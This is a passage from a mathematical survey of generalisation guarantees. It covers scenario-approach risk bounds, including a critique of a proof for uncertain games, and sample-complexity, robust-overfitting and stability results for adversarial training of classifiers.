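Setting m = k gives the 2018 argument. With N = 100, k = 1 and ε = 0.086, the bound is 0.0136 for m = 1 and 0.0030 for m = 11. The 2018 argument adds up the probabilities of a hundred groups without accounting for how the groups are related. Consistency lets us use the fact that only one group at a time can determine the solution.

No single m works best for all complexities. Garatti and Campi's formula amounts to dividing β evenly among the N values of m from 0 to N − 1. Let t be the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

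(β/N) · Σ from m = k to N − 1 of C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k).

Then ε(k) = 1 − t. The total stays within β because, for each m, the probabilities of all possible complexities add up to 1. For N = 100 and β = 0.01, solving both formulas numerically gives the following bounds.

| Complexity | 2018 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
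| 5 | 0.250 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.230 |

For 1,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the certified risk falls from 5.4% to 3.1% at complexity 6 and from 7.7% to 4.0% at complexity 11.

The basic sampled min-max problem is consistent even if ℓ is not convex in x, since extra constraints can never lower the minimum. So the tighter bound applies, provided the user finds the global minimum and breaks ties by a preference fixed in advance. A local search may not be consistent, because an additional constraint can lead it to a different local minimum even though the old solution still satisfies every constraint. In that case, only the 2018 bound applies.

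The structure of some nonconvex problems limits their complexity. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) applies the theory to problems where the uncertain quantity is an added term in the constraints. In the simplest case, a constraint has the form g(x) + δ ≤ 0 and only the largest sampled δ matters, so one scenario per constraint is enough, however irregular g is.

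### Bounds from sample compression

Learning theorists reached similar bounds by a different route. In 1986, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression, the idea that if a learning algorithm would return the same result from a few of its training examples, that result probably works on new ones. *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2023) compares several families of bounds on support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on a subset of the training examples. Across 13 datasets, the scenario bounds were often the tightest when the classifier could fit every training example. They were also always below 1, while other kinds of bounds can exceed 1 and then carry no information.

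Berger's result covers problems where a cap on the complexity is known but degeneracy cannot be ruled out. Discrete distributions are a common example, because the same scenario can be drawn twice. He minimises the expression above over m, with k set to the cap. For a cap of 2, N = 100 and β = 0.01, this gives a risk bound of 0.094, compared with 0.125 from the original compression bound, 0.106 from the 2025 theorem and 0.065 from the exact convex theorem. Berger describes his bound as very close to the convex one, which is fair for the larger samples he plots, but the difference is substantial with 100 scenarios. The proof of the convex theorem uses equalities for samples of every size, including sizes above N, and degeneracy turns these into inequalities.

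*Learning by Compression* deals with the behaviour for very large N. It also allows the solution to fail on some of the training examples, if one adds their number (not counting any twice) to the complexity. Garatti and Campi prove that with confidence 1 − β,

V ≤ k/N + max(1, 2 ln(1/β)) / √N,

for all values of k simultaneously. The earlier formula leaves a margin of order √(ln N / N). The new margin shrinks at the same rate as the error in estimating the probability of one fixed event, so choosing the solution from the data does not slow down the estimate of its risk. For samples of ordinary size, however, the change makes the bound worse. The proof puts all of β on the single value m = N − √N (rounded up to a whole number), and with N = 100 and β = 0.01 the resulting bound is 0.376 at complexity 1, compared with 0.086 from the even division.

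High complexity does not always mean high risk. In an example from *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, every scenario forbids one whole number, and the rule returns the sum of all the forbidden numbers plus 1. Each positive number in the sample affects the result, so no small group of them reproduces it. The solution fails only if a new draw equals this result, which is larger than every number in the sample. By the calculation for a single threshold, the probability of this is rarely high, yet the bounds based on k are useless here. The rule is not consistent, since a new number can change the result even if the old result is still permitted. It is an open question whether a consistent rule with reliably low risk can lack compression entirely.

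### Games with uncertain moves

So far, uncertainty has affected the objective value of a choice or whether the choice is allowed, and only one player has had to satisfy the scenario constraints. In the game studied by Peng and colleagues, each scenario δ restricts both players' moves to the sets X_δ and Y_δ, and V is the probability that a new scenario rules out x\* or y\*.

V measures neither the payoff nor what a player could gain by making a different move, and a larger gain would not change V. In the numerical example, if the opponent were committed to y\* = 2, the minimising player could lower the payoff from about 36.6 to −40 by switching from x\* = 1.5 to x = −2, which every scenario also permits. The pair is a solution only because the opponent moves second and would respond to the switch.

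Because a nonconvex game may have no Nash equilibrium (a pair of moves from which neither player gains by deviating alone), Peng and colleagues study two weaker kinds of solution. One is the approximately stationary pair, at which each player's payoff has almost no slope, or a slope that points towards moves the constraints forbid. The residual measures how far a pair is from meeting this condition exactly. A stationary pair need not be good for either player, since the slope is also zero where a player does worst. The other is the global minimax point, at which the minimising player chooses the move with the smallest worst-case payoff and the opponent then responds as well as possible.

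### A gap in the proof for stationary pairs

For approximately stationary pairs, the paper assumes that X_δ and Y_δ are convex, closed and bounded, but the payoff can be any smooth function. The paper claims the tighter 2025 bound for these pairs in its first theorem, so the proof has to establish consistency.

The proof starts with a pair that has the lowest possible residual and then adds scenarios. If the old pair remains legal, its residual cannot have risen, because the sets of legal moves have shrunk and the constraints block at least as many directions as before. So the proof's conclusion that the old pair "remains valid" is correct. But consistency requires the rule to return the same pair, and the candidates now include pairs that were not stationary before.

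The following example is not in the paper. The minimising player faces the cost −(x − 1)² on the interval from −3 to 4, and the rule picks the stationary point nearest zero. The stationary points are x = 1, where the slope is zero (and the cost is highest), and the endpoints −3 and 4, where the cost would fall only outside the interval. The rule returns x = 1. A new scenario then shrinks the interval to −0.5 to 4. The point x = 1 is still allowed and still stationary, but the new endpoint −0.5 is also stationary and is closer to zero. The rule now returns −0.5, which violates the consistency property. This becomes a game if we subtract y² from the cost and let the opponent choose y between −1 and 1. The opponent always plays y = 0, and nothing else changes.

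All the stationary points in the example have a residual of zero, so picking the lowest residual does not determine which one to return. More generally, under the paper's assumptions, a standard fixed-point argument guarantees at least one pair with a residual of exactly zero. When there are several, the outcome depends on a tie-break that the proof does not specify. The tie-break that the paper suggests for its other solutions, the smallest distance from the origin, fails in this example.

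The difficulty can also arise with convex–concave payoffs. Take the payoff (x − 1)y, with x between −1 and 3 and y between −1 and 1. The only Nash equilibrium is x = 1, y = 0. If a new scenario forbids negative y, this equilibrium remains, but every x from −1 to 1 now forms an equilibrium with y = 0, and the one nearest the origin is x = 0. The paper's opening result on Nash equilibria in convex–concave games breaks ties by choosing the equilibrium nearest the origin, so it needs the same check.

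Some selection rules avoid the problem. If the payoff is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y (curved everywhere by at least a fixed amount), there is only one stationary pair for any sets of moves. An old pair that remains legal is still stationary, so the rule must return it. More generally, a rule is consistent if it ranks all pairs by a score that does not depend on the scenarios and returns the best legal one. Such a rule could minimise the steepness of the payoff and break ties by distance from the origin. In the example, this rule keeps x = 1 as long as it is legal, but if the interval shrinks to [2, 4], the rule returns x = 2, which is not stationary. Keeping the old pair until a scenario forbids it does not work, because the result depends on the order in which the scenarios arrive.

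The counterexamples show that the proof is incomplete, not that V exceeds the claimed bound more often than β allows. The paper also says that the bound holds for any point that meets the stationarity condition, whichever algorithm found it, but the proof does not support that either. The version available in May 2026 still contains the step. Until someone repairs it, a user can use the 2018 bound, which requires only a fixed rule that returns legal moves. At complexity 2 with 100 scenarios and β = 0.01, the 2018 bound is 16.5%, compared with 10.6% for the claimed bound.

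### Global minimax points

Peng and colleagues point out that global minimax points are not consistent in general. A game with two moves for each player shows why. The minimising player's move A has a payoff of 5 against the opponent's first move and 4 against the second, while move B has payoffs of 3 and 8. The worst case is 5 for A and 8 for B, so the solution is A, followed by the opponent's first move. If a new scenario forbids the opponent's second move, this solution is still legal, but the worst case for B falls to 3 and the minimising player now prefers B. A scenario can thus change the solution by removing an opponent's move that made another option unattractive.

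Their second theorem therefore uses the 2018 bound. It holds for nonconvex sets of moves, provided the sets are closed and bounded and a fixed rule breaks ties.

Peng and colleagues tested this theorem on the same numerical example, where the permitted moves lie between δ and 2δ in absolute value. For each N from 1 to 100, they drew 200 samples, solved each game, and estimated V from 10,000 test draws. With β = 0.01, the estimated V never exceeded the bound.

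The test was easy to pass, as the distribution of V in this example shows. Except in very small samples, x\* equals the largest sampled δ and y\* equals twice the smallest, or the same with both signs reversed. The complexity is therefore 2, and a new scenario rules out the pair exactly when it falls outside the sampled range. This is the same event as in the midrange example, so V has the same distribution. For N = 100, V exceeds the certified 16.5% with a probability of about three in ten million, so 200 repetitions were very unlikely to produce a violation. V stays below 6.5% in 99% of samples, so a bound less than half as high would also have passed.

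The pair in this example happens to be consistent, because any scenario that leaves it legal lies within the sampled range and changes nothing. The 2025 bound of 10.6% therefore holds here too. Peng and colleagues report that the tighter bound held numerically, and they take this as a strong hint that a tight theorem for global minimax points may exist. The game with moves A and B makes such a theorem less likely without further conditions, because it violates the property the tighter bound relies on.

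### Certifying every legal pair at once

Certifying all legal moves together avoids the trouble with selection rules. *On the probabilistic feasibility of solutions in multi-agent optimization problems under uncertainty* (Pantazis, Fele and Margellos, 2020) does this for convex constraints. It defines the violation probability of the whole region that satisfies the N sampled constraints as the highest V of any point in it. If k is the number of scenarios whose removal, individually, would enlarge the region, the 2018 formula with this k bounds V for every point in the region at once. The proof uses the fact that every point in a convex region is a mixture of corner points, so a new convex constraint satisfied at the corners holds throughout the region.

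For a game, this means nobody has to know which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will reach one. If the sets of moves meet the conditions of Pantazis and colleagues, which include convexity and a region with a non-empty interior, the guarantee covers every approximately stationary pair an algorithm might return. The guarantee therefore holds whichever algorithm is used, though at a higher risk level. The proof by Peng and colleagues does not establish this.

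We can also treat the whole region of legal pairs as the solution. The region changes exactly when a new scenario removes part of it, and it does not depend on the order of the scenarios, so it is consistent. The 2025 bound then applies to the probability that a new scenario rules out at least one pair in the region, even if the problem is nonconvex. In the experiment of Peng and colleagues, the largest and smallest δ determine the whole region, so its complexity is 2. With 100 scenarios, the bound of 10.6% holds for every legal pair, including the global minimax point, for which their theorem gives 16.5%.

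Many games are less favourable, because a region in many dimensions can depend on a large share of the scenarios even if a particular equilibrium depends on only a few. If the region depends on all N scenarios, the bound is 1. Pantazis and colleagues avoid this problem in a special case where the constraints are certain and the uncertain cost depends only on the agents' combined decision, as when a fleet of electric vehicles charges from one grid. Their guarantee for the optimal solution depends on the number of variables in one agent's decision, not on the number of agents.

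## How many examples does adversarial training need before its robustness carries over to new draws?

The basic scenario bounds do not cover adversarial training, because they require a solution that satisfies every sampled constraint, whereas adversarial training minimises an average loss. Learning theorists instead ask how many examples are needed to bring the average robust loss on the training sample close to the expected robust loss on new draws.

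### The expected robust loss

Adversarial training is supposed to make the expected robust loss small,

L(x) = E[ max over a in A of ℓ(x, (u + a, c)) ],

where the expected value is over a new draw (u, c) from P. It actually minimises L_N(x), the average of the same worst-case loss over the N training examples.

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then L(x) is the adversarial risk and L_N(x) is the share of training examples on which the adversary can cause a mistake. A small generalisation gap L − L_N is only useful if L_N is also small. For example, an attack doesn't widen the gap for a classifier that ignores its input, but such a classifier usually makes too many mistakes to be useful.

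If a network is chosen without looking at the sample, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 10,000 examples are enough to estimate its adversarial risk to within 2.7 percentage points with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, however large the network or the perturbation set. This bound does not apply to the training sample, because training picked the weights that do well on it. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a residual network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network resisted the attack on about 96% of the training images but on only 47% of the test images, a much larger gap than in ordinary training.

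The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which means bounding the gap for every classifier in a class at once, so that the bound also covers whichever one training picks. To measure how much freedom the class has, attach a random sign sᵢ = ±1 to each training example and see how large (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · (loss on example i) can get when x is chosen to suit the signs. The average over all signs is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, Rad. It is high if the class can do badly on an arbitrary half of the examples and well on the rest, in which case a good result on the sample means little. For losses between 0 and 1, with confidence 1 − β and for every x in the class,

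L(x) ≤ L_N(x) + 2·Rad + 3·√( ln(2/β) / (2N) ).

The formula is the same with and without an adversary, but Rad is computed from different losses. Two classifiers that give every training input the same label have the same ordinary training errors, but they may label nearby points differently, so their maximum losses over A can differ. The class may therefore produce many more patterns of loss on the same sample when there is an adversary.

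### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, one can calculate the effect of the maximum by hand. The classifier has one weight per input coordinate, d in all, and predicts the sign of the score x·u. Suppose the adversary may change every coordinate by up to r. The worst change moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score in favour of the correct label from c(x·u) to

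c(x·u) − r‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the sum with random signs, this penalty is multiplied by s₁ + … + s_N, which is typically about √N in size. When the sum of the signs is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the class can exploit it by making ‖x‖₁ large. If the weights have a Euclidean length of at most W, ‖x‖₁ can reach W√d, with all weights equal in size.

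Yin and colleagues turn this into upper and lower bounds. Let Rad₀ be the complexity of the scores without an adversary and Rad₁ the complexity of the worst-case scores. (A loss that changes by at most K times the change in score has a complexity of at most K times Rad₁.) If the p-norm of the weights is at most W, then

max( Rad₀, κ·rW·d^(1−1/p)/√N ) ≤ Rad₁ ≤ Rad₀ + rW·d^(1−1/p)/√N,

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. For Euclidean length, p = 2, the extra term grows like √d. It does not grow with d if the limit is on the sum of absolute weights, p = 1. In experiments on handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues found that penalising this sum reduced the adversarial generalisation error, and that the gap grew with the dimension of the inputs.

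Despite the factor √d, the relative increase in complexity caused by the adversary often doesn't grow with the dimension. With Euclidean weights, Rad₀ has no explicit dependence on d, but it is proportional to the typical length of the inputs, which grows like √d if every coordinate has a typical size t. The adversary then raises the complexity by a fraction of at most about 0.7·r/t in any dimension, or about 7% when r is a tenth of t. The relative increase does grow with d if the inputs stay short, for example because most coordinates are close to zero, while the adversary can still change every coordinate.

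The extra term also depends on how perturbations are measured. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the result to perturbations measured in any norm. If both the perturbation and the weights are limited in Euclidean length, the extra term is at most rW/(2√N), which does not depend on dimension. The √d appears when the adversary may change every coordinate and the limit on the weights permits many small weights.

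### A Gaussian example in which robustness needs more data

These bounds describe the worst case over a class, and they do not show that robust learning needs more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that it sometimes does, whatever the training algorithm or model family. In their set-up, as described in the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the label c is +1 or −1, and the input is cθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The unknown vector θ has length √d, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

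When d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, a learner can build a classifier from a single example by multiplying it by its label and using the result as the weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the weak signals in the 10,000 coordinates add up, and the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 new draws wrong.

An adversary that can change each coordinate by 0.5 succeeds on practically every input. A coordinate adds 1 on average to the score for the correct label, but the average absolute weight is about 4.1, nearly all of it noise, so the adversary can subtract about 2 per coordinate. Robust classification is still possible, because with θ as the weights the adversary can subtract only 0.5 per coordinate and almost never succeeds. Averaging ten examples removes enough of the noise to lower the adversarial risk to about 0.5%.

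If σ stays at half of d^(1/4), one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy as d grows, but the number needed for robustness grows like √d, because the noise variance does. With 100 million coordinates, the averaging rule needs about 480 examples before the adversary fails on half of the inputs. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives the general lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues as order √d/log d.

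The same example shows how loose a uniform bound can be. Ten examples were enough to get the risk below 1%. But if the weights have length 1 and the loss starts to rise when the worst-case score falls below 40, the Rademacher bound needs about 100,000 examples to certify a gap of at most ten percentage points at 99% confidence. With the ideal weights, worst-case scores are around 50. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution with inputs of this length and for every classifier in the class, including those that no reasonable training method would choose.

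### When minimising the training loss fails

In learnability theory, the number of examples must suffice for every distribution P. In ordinary classification, this number depends on the VC dimension D of the class, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If D is finite, picking any member with the fewest training errors is enough, and the required number of examples is roughly proportional to D.

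This recipe can fail completely against an adversary, even for D = 1. Montasser and colleagues take 3m inputs, all with the correct label +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in their class is assigned a different group of m inputs. It outputs −1 at one point in the perturbation set of each input in its group, but never at the input itself, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point.

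All the classifiers label the 3m inputs correctly, and D is at most 1 because no two classifiers answer −1 at the same point. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier to answer −1 at both points and another to answer −1 at just one of them, so the two classifiers would share a point. Under attack, however, each classifier fails on its own group of m inputs, and every group of m inputs belongs to some classifier, so every possible pattern of m failures occurs.

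Now let P be uniform over 2m of the 3m inputs, without telling the learner which. Some classifier in the class has an adversarial risk of 0, because it fails only on the m inputs that P leaves out. A learner who sees m examples can avoid failures on those, but must place its m failures among the inputs it hasn't seen, without knowing which of them P includes. On average the adversarial risk is at least 1/4, and for some choice of P it exceeds 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for every m into one class, still with D = 1, for which no sample size is enough. The result applies to any proper learner, which is one that must return a member of the class. Adversarial training attempts proper learning, since it looks for the best weights for a fixed architecture.

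The construction is artificial, and its class excludes the constant answer +1, which would solve the problem perfectly. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any interesting class of neural networks behaves this way. The failure also requires a rich perturbation set. If the adversary has at most M options per input, minimising the robust loss on the training examples works, with a number of examples proportional to D·log M, up to smaller factors. For digital images, M is finite but huge. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image may move by up to eight steps in either direction, M can reach 17³⁰⁷², whose natural logarithm is about 8,700.

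### Voting

In the construction with 3m inputs, a majority vote of any three different classifiers answers +1 everywhere, because no two of them answer −1 at the same point. An adversary therefore cannot change the vote's answer by perturbing the input. The vote is not in the original class, so the impossibility result does not apply to it.

Montasser and colleagues showed that some form of voting can learn robustly for every class with finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. They first assume that some classifier in the class has an adversarial risk of 0. Their learner minimises the robust loss on every small subset of the training sample to produce a pool of classifiers. It then sorts the possibly infinite set of perturbed training inputs into finitely many types, placing two inputs in the same type if each classifier in the pool gives both the same label. A boosting algorithm picks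 classifiers from the pool, giving more weight to the types that earlier picks got wrong, until at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every type. Finally, the learner reduces the number of voters while keeping the majority correct.

The resulting vote depends on only k training examples, so a sample-compression bound applies:

adversarial risk ≤ (k·ln N + ln(1/β)) / (N − k), with confidence 1 − β.

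Here k is of the order D·D\*. The dual VC dimension D\* is the VC dimension with the roles reversed, that is, the largest number of classifiers whose answers can combine in every possible way as the input varies. D\* is always below 2^(D+1), and for some classes it gets that large, so the bound on the number of examples can be exponential in D. The number of training runs is of the order N^D. Montasser and colleagues also treat the case where no classifier is perfectly robust, at the cost of a number of examples that grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, up to logarithms. (ε is then the allowed excess over the best risk in the class.)

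Two papers from 2026 remove the exponential dependence. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote, a standard technique called bagging. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, then with confidence 1 − β the adversarial risk of the vote is at most a constant times

(D + ln(1/β)) / N.

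About D\* + ln(1/β) training runs are enough, and they can all run in parallel. Montasser also proves that some dependence on D\* is unavoidable for a learner that can use the class only through such runs. For every D there are classes with D\* = 2^(D+1) − 1 on which any learner limited to D\* − 1 runs, however much data it has, can end up with an adversarial risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For D = 10, such a learner needs at least 2,047 runs, whereas in ordinary learning a vote among the predictors from three runs is enough.

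Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtained the same rate independently and also the best possible rate when no classifier is perfectly robust. If R is the lowest adversarial risk in the class, their learner achieves a risk of at most

R + C·( √( R·(D + ln(1/β)) / N ) + (D + ln(1/β)) / N )

with confidence 1 − β, for some constant C. Montasser's bound for this case has an additional logarithmic factor. The learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri keeps each training example with probability 1/2, minimises the robust loss on the examples kept, and combines the classifiers from all possible subsets.

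Their proof for the perfectly robust case sets aside each example in turn, trains the vote on the others, and counts the number of examples, q, on which the vote then fails under attack. For each of these, it fixes one perturbation that causes the failure. At least half of the subsets that omit the example must produce a classifier that is wrong on this perturbation, while every subset that includes the example produces one that is right. Counting shows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce classifiers that are wrong on q/5 or more of the fixed perturbations. A class of VC dimension D can produce only about (eq/D)^D different patterns of error on q points, so one pattern with at least q/5 errors must occur for a substantial share of the subsets. But all the subsets with this pattern omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do that. These two bounds are compatible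 only if q ≤ 60D. By the symmetry argument used earlier for scenarios, the mean adversarial risk after N examples is therefore at most 60D/(N + 1).

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. This is compatible with the Gaussian example because an adversary can still increase the number of examples needed for an easier distribution. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is about d, so with 10,000 coordinates a guarantee for every distribution requires tens of thousands of examples or more, with or without an adversary. The Gaussian distribution is far easier than the worst case, and requires one example for ordinary learning and about ten for robust learning.

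### Problems with infinite VC dimension

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, only the two classifiers that always give the same answer can be robust. If a perfectly robust classifier exists, a learner can then identify it from a single example, even when the class contains every possible classifier. In a less extreme case, the inputs have infinitely many features and the adversary can corrupt all but d of them. A linear classifier that uses only those d features can be learned from a number of examples proportional to d.

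*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) defines a dimension that covers these cases, using a graph whose points are all the datasets of a given size that some classifier in the class can label robustly. Two datasets are connected if they differ in exactly one example and the differing examples have opposite labels but overlapping perturbation sets. A learner cannot tell from an input in the overlap alone which label is correct. The dimension measures how often such conflicts are unavoidable. A class is robustly learnable exactly when the dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed is then proportional to the dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser's 2026 result implies that the dimension is at most a constant times D, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had conjectured.

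The 2022 paper also identifies a weakness of adversarial training that more data does not fix. Adversarial training uses the perturbation sets of the training examples but not those of other inputs. Suppose a third point lies between each positive and each negative input, and a coin flip has decided which of the two the adversary can move there. A learner who knows all the perturbation sets can label every such point correctly without seeing any data, but one who knows them only for the training examples has to guess the rest, and its mean adversarial risk is at least 1/6 in the worst case. The class in this example has infinite VC dimension, so the example does not contradict the bagging results. For the usual perturbation sets, such as all changes smaller than r, the same rule applies to every input, so the perturbation set of a new input is known, but adversarial training does not use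 it when predicting.

### What the bounds give for deep networks

The VC bounds give no usable number for a deep network of ordinary size. Yin and colleagues note that the VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters. If the VC dimension is one million, the leave-one-out bound for voting with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 60,000,000/50,001, or about 1,200, but a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway. Getting the bound below 1 would take 60 million images. The high-probability theorems from 2026 leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the risk falls with N but do not give a percentage for a given network.

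Rademacher bounds can be much smaller than bounds that count the weights, because they depend on the weights' size instead. For networks whose layers stretch their inputs by a total factor of at most T, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of the worst-case scores is at least a constant times T·r·√(d/N), plus a term that depends on the length of the inputs. This grows with the square root of the dimension d, whereas bounds for ordinary training depend on the dimension only logarithmically. A high complexity limits only what uniform convergence can prove about the class, so a particular trained network may still have a small gap. Awasthi and colleagues described the bounds available in 2020 as too loose, and vacuous in many settings. Their own neural network bounds cover only one hidden layer.

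PAC-Bayes bounds take another route. Instead of one network, they cover a random one, drawn from a distribution over weights that training has produced, the posterior. The user must also fix a second distribution, the prior, before seeing the data. Since the standard theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, it also holds for the robust loss: with confidence 1 − β,

mean adversarial risk ≤ mean robust training error + √( (KL + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N) ),

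where KL, the relative entropy, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The adversary may even see which network was drawn before choosing a perturbation. If the networks vote, an error of the majority means that at least half of them err at the same point, so the adversarial risk of the vote is at most twice the mean.

For 50,000 images and β = 0.01, the margin is at most ten percentage points if KL is below about 990. Suppose the prior and the posterior are both Gaussian, with the same spread in each of ten million weights, and the prior is centred on the initial weights. KL then stays below 990 only if the random noise added to the weights is at least about 70 times as long as the distance that training moved them, and the network would have to remain robust under that noise. Using part of the data to choose the prior, or adapting the noise to each weight, can improve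 on this, but the network must still tolerate considerable imprecision in its weights.

All of these bounds also assume that we can compute the robust training error. Awasthi and colleagues point out that even checking whether a given model is robust at a given input is NP-hard in general. An attack, such as the one behind the 96% figure for CIFAR-10, may miss some harmful perturbations, so it can underestimate the error. A valid certificate needs an upper limit on the worst-case loss, which Yin and colleagues obtain for networks with one hidden layer by relaxing the inner maximisation. A certificate based on a held-out test set needs such limits too. With 10,000 test images and an upper limit on the loss for each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound at most 2.7 percentage points above the average of these limits at the confidence used earlier, regardless of how many weights the network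 has.

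## Why can robustness on the training set fail to generalise, and does the training algorithm matter?

The bounds in the previous section hold for every classifier in a class, whichever algorithm picked it. But a single network can become less robust during training, even though the class, the data and the adversary stay the same. A theory that explains this has to account for the training algorithm.

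### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) made the first systematic measurements of this deterioration, which they call robust overfitting. In one experiment they trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. Before every weight update, an attack called projected gradient descent changed each image in ten small steps to raise the loss, without moving any colour value by more than 8/255 of its range. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after 100 epochs and again after 150.

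The network did best shortly after the first drop, when it mislabelled 43.2% of the test images under attack. By the end of training this robust error had risen to 51.4%, although the robust error on the training images kept falling. The same happened on SVHN (pictures of house numbers), a 100-class version of CIFAR and ImageNet (a large photograph collection).

| Images | Radius | Robust test error, best and final | Ordinary test error at the same points |
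|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0%, 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2%, 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9%, 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7%, 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

On the three smaller collections, the ordinary error fell slightly while the robust error rose, so testing only on unaltered images would not have revealed the problem. A weak training attack cannot explain the rise, because the adversary is the same in training and testing. The ImageNet figures are less certain because Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train published networks, and the final robust error varied by about nine points over the last five epochs.

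The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With a smaller network, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and stopped when the robust error on these was lowest. The robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% if they had used the test set to choose when to stop. Early stopping also changed how newer methods compared with plain adversarial training. One of them, TRADES, had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 as an advance, but plain adversarial training did just as well when stopped early.

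Used alone, no other remedy beat early stopping. Blanking out part of each image gave a final error of 48.8%, blending pairs of images 49.1%, and penalties on large weights 53.0% or more. Adding 500,000 images labelled by a classifier helped only when combined with early stopping, and together they brought the error down to 40.2%. Wider networks had lower robust error both at their best point and at the end of training, but their error still rose between the two.

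Robust overfitting is still a problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares four perturbation radii on CIFAR-10 and finds that the overfitting is more severe at the larger radii and milder at 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a "central failure mode" of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it.

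### How far one example moves the solution

In the scenario approach, the guarantee depends on how many examples affect the solution. When a network is trained by gradient descent, almost every training image changes the weights a little, so that number is too large to give a useful guarantee. Algorithmic stability instead measures how much difference one example makes.

Suppose we train once on N examples and again after replacing example i with a fresh draw. The second solution was trained without the old example i, so its average loss on that example equals the average loss on a new draw. The first solution's loss on example i, averaged over all i, is the training loss. If replacing one example never changes the loss on any input by more than s, the mean generalisation gap is therefore at most s. This bound concerns only the average over training samples, so it has no confidence level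 1 − β.

For gradient descent, we can find s by following the two training runs step by step, as Hardt, Recht and Singer did for ordinary training in 2016. We assume that the loss is convex in the weights x, and that moving the weights changes the loss by at most G times the distance moved and its gradient by at most H times that distance. Both runs start from the same weights and process one example per step, in the same random order, with step size α.

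In most steps, both runs process the same example. If α is at most 1/H, such a step cannot increase the distance between them, because any difference between their gradients pulls them together and the step is too short to overshoot. On average, the runs process different examples in one step out of N. Each run then moves by at most αG, so the distance grows by at most 2αG. After T steps the expected distance is therefore at most 2GαT/N, and the mean gap is at most G times this, or 2G²αT/N. The gap therefore stays small even after long training if N is large enough.

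### What the inner maximum changes

The argument about steps on the same example fails in adversarial training because the gradient of a worst-case loss is taken at the worst perturbation, which may differ between two runs even if their weights are almost identical.

Suppose a model has a single weight x, the training input is u = 0, and an adversary can move the input by up to 0.1. The worst-case logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(0.1·|x|)). It has a kink at x = 0, where the slope changes from about −0.05 on the left to 0.05 on the right. If two training runs are at x = 0.001 and x = −0.001, a gradient step of size 0.1 takes them to about −0.004 and 0.004. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.008, although both runs processed the same example. Without the adversary, the loss at u = 0 doesn't depend on x, so neither run would have moved.

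Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, work out the consequences. Let J be the most by which the gradient can change per unit of change in the input. Two perturbations within the radius r are at most 2r apart, so the gradients of the worst-case loss can differ by an extra 2Jr however close the weights are. Each step may then add 2αJr to the distance, and this can happen at every step instead of one in N. For step sizes α₁, …, α_T, all at most 1/H, the result is

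mean generalisation gap ≤ 2G · (J·r + G/N) · (α₁ + … + α_T).

Setting r = 0 gives the bound for ordinary training. When r > 0, the bound contains a term that grows with the radius and the length of training but does not shrink as N grows.

Part of this term may come from the method of proof. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for some losses with gradient jumps of this size, the runs' weights drift apart by an amount of order Jrα√T + GαT/N. This leaves a factor of √T between the two bounds, and the lower bound applies to the distance between the weights, not to the gap. For a fixed number of weights and steps, uniform convergence implies that the gap vanishes as N grows, so it must eventually fall below the term in r.

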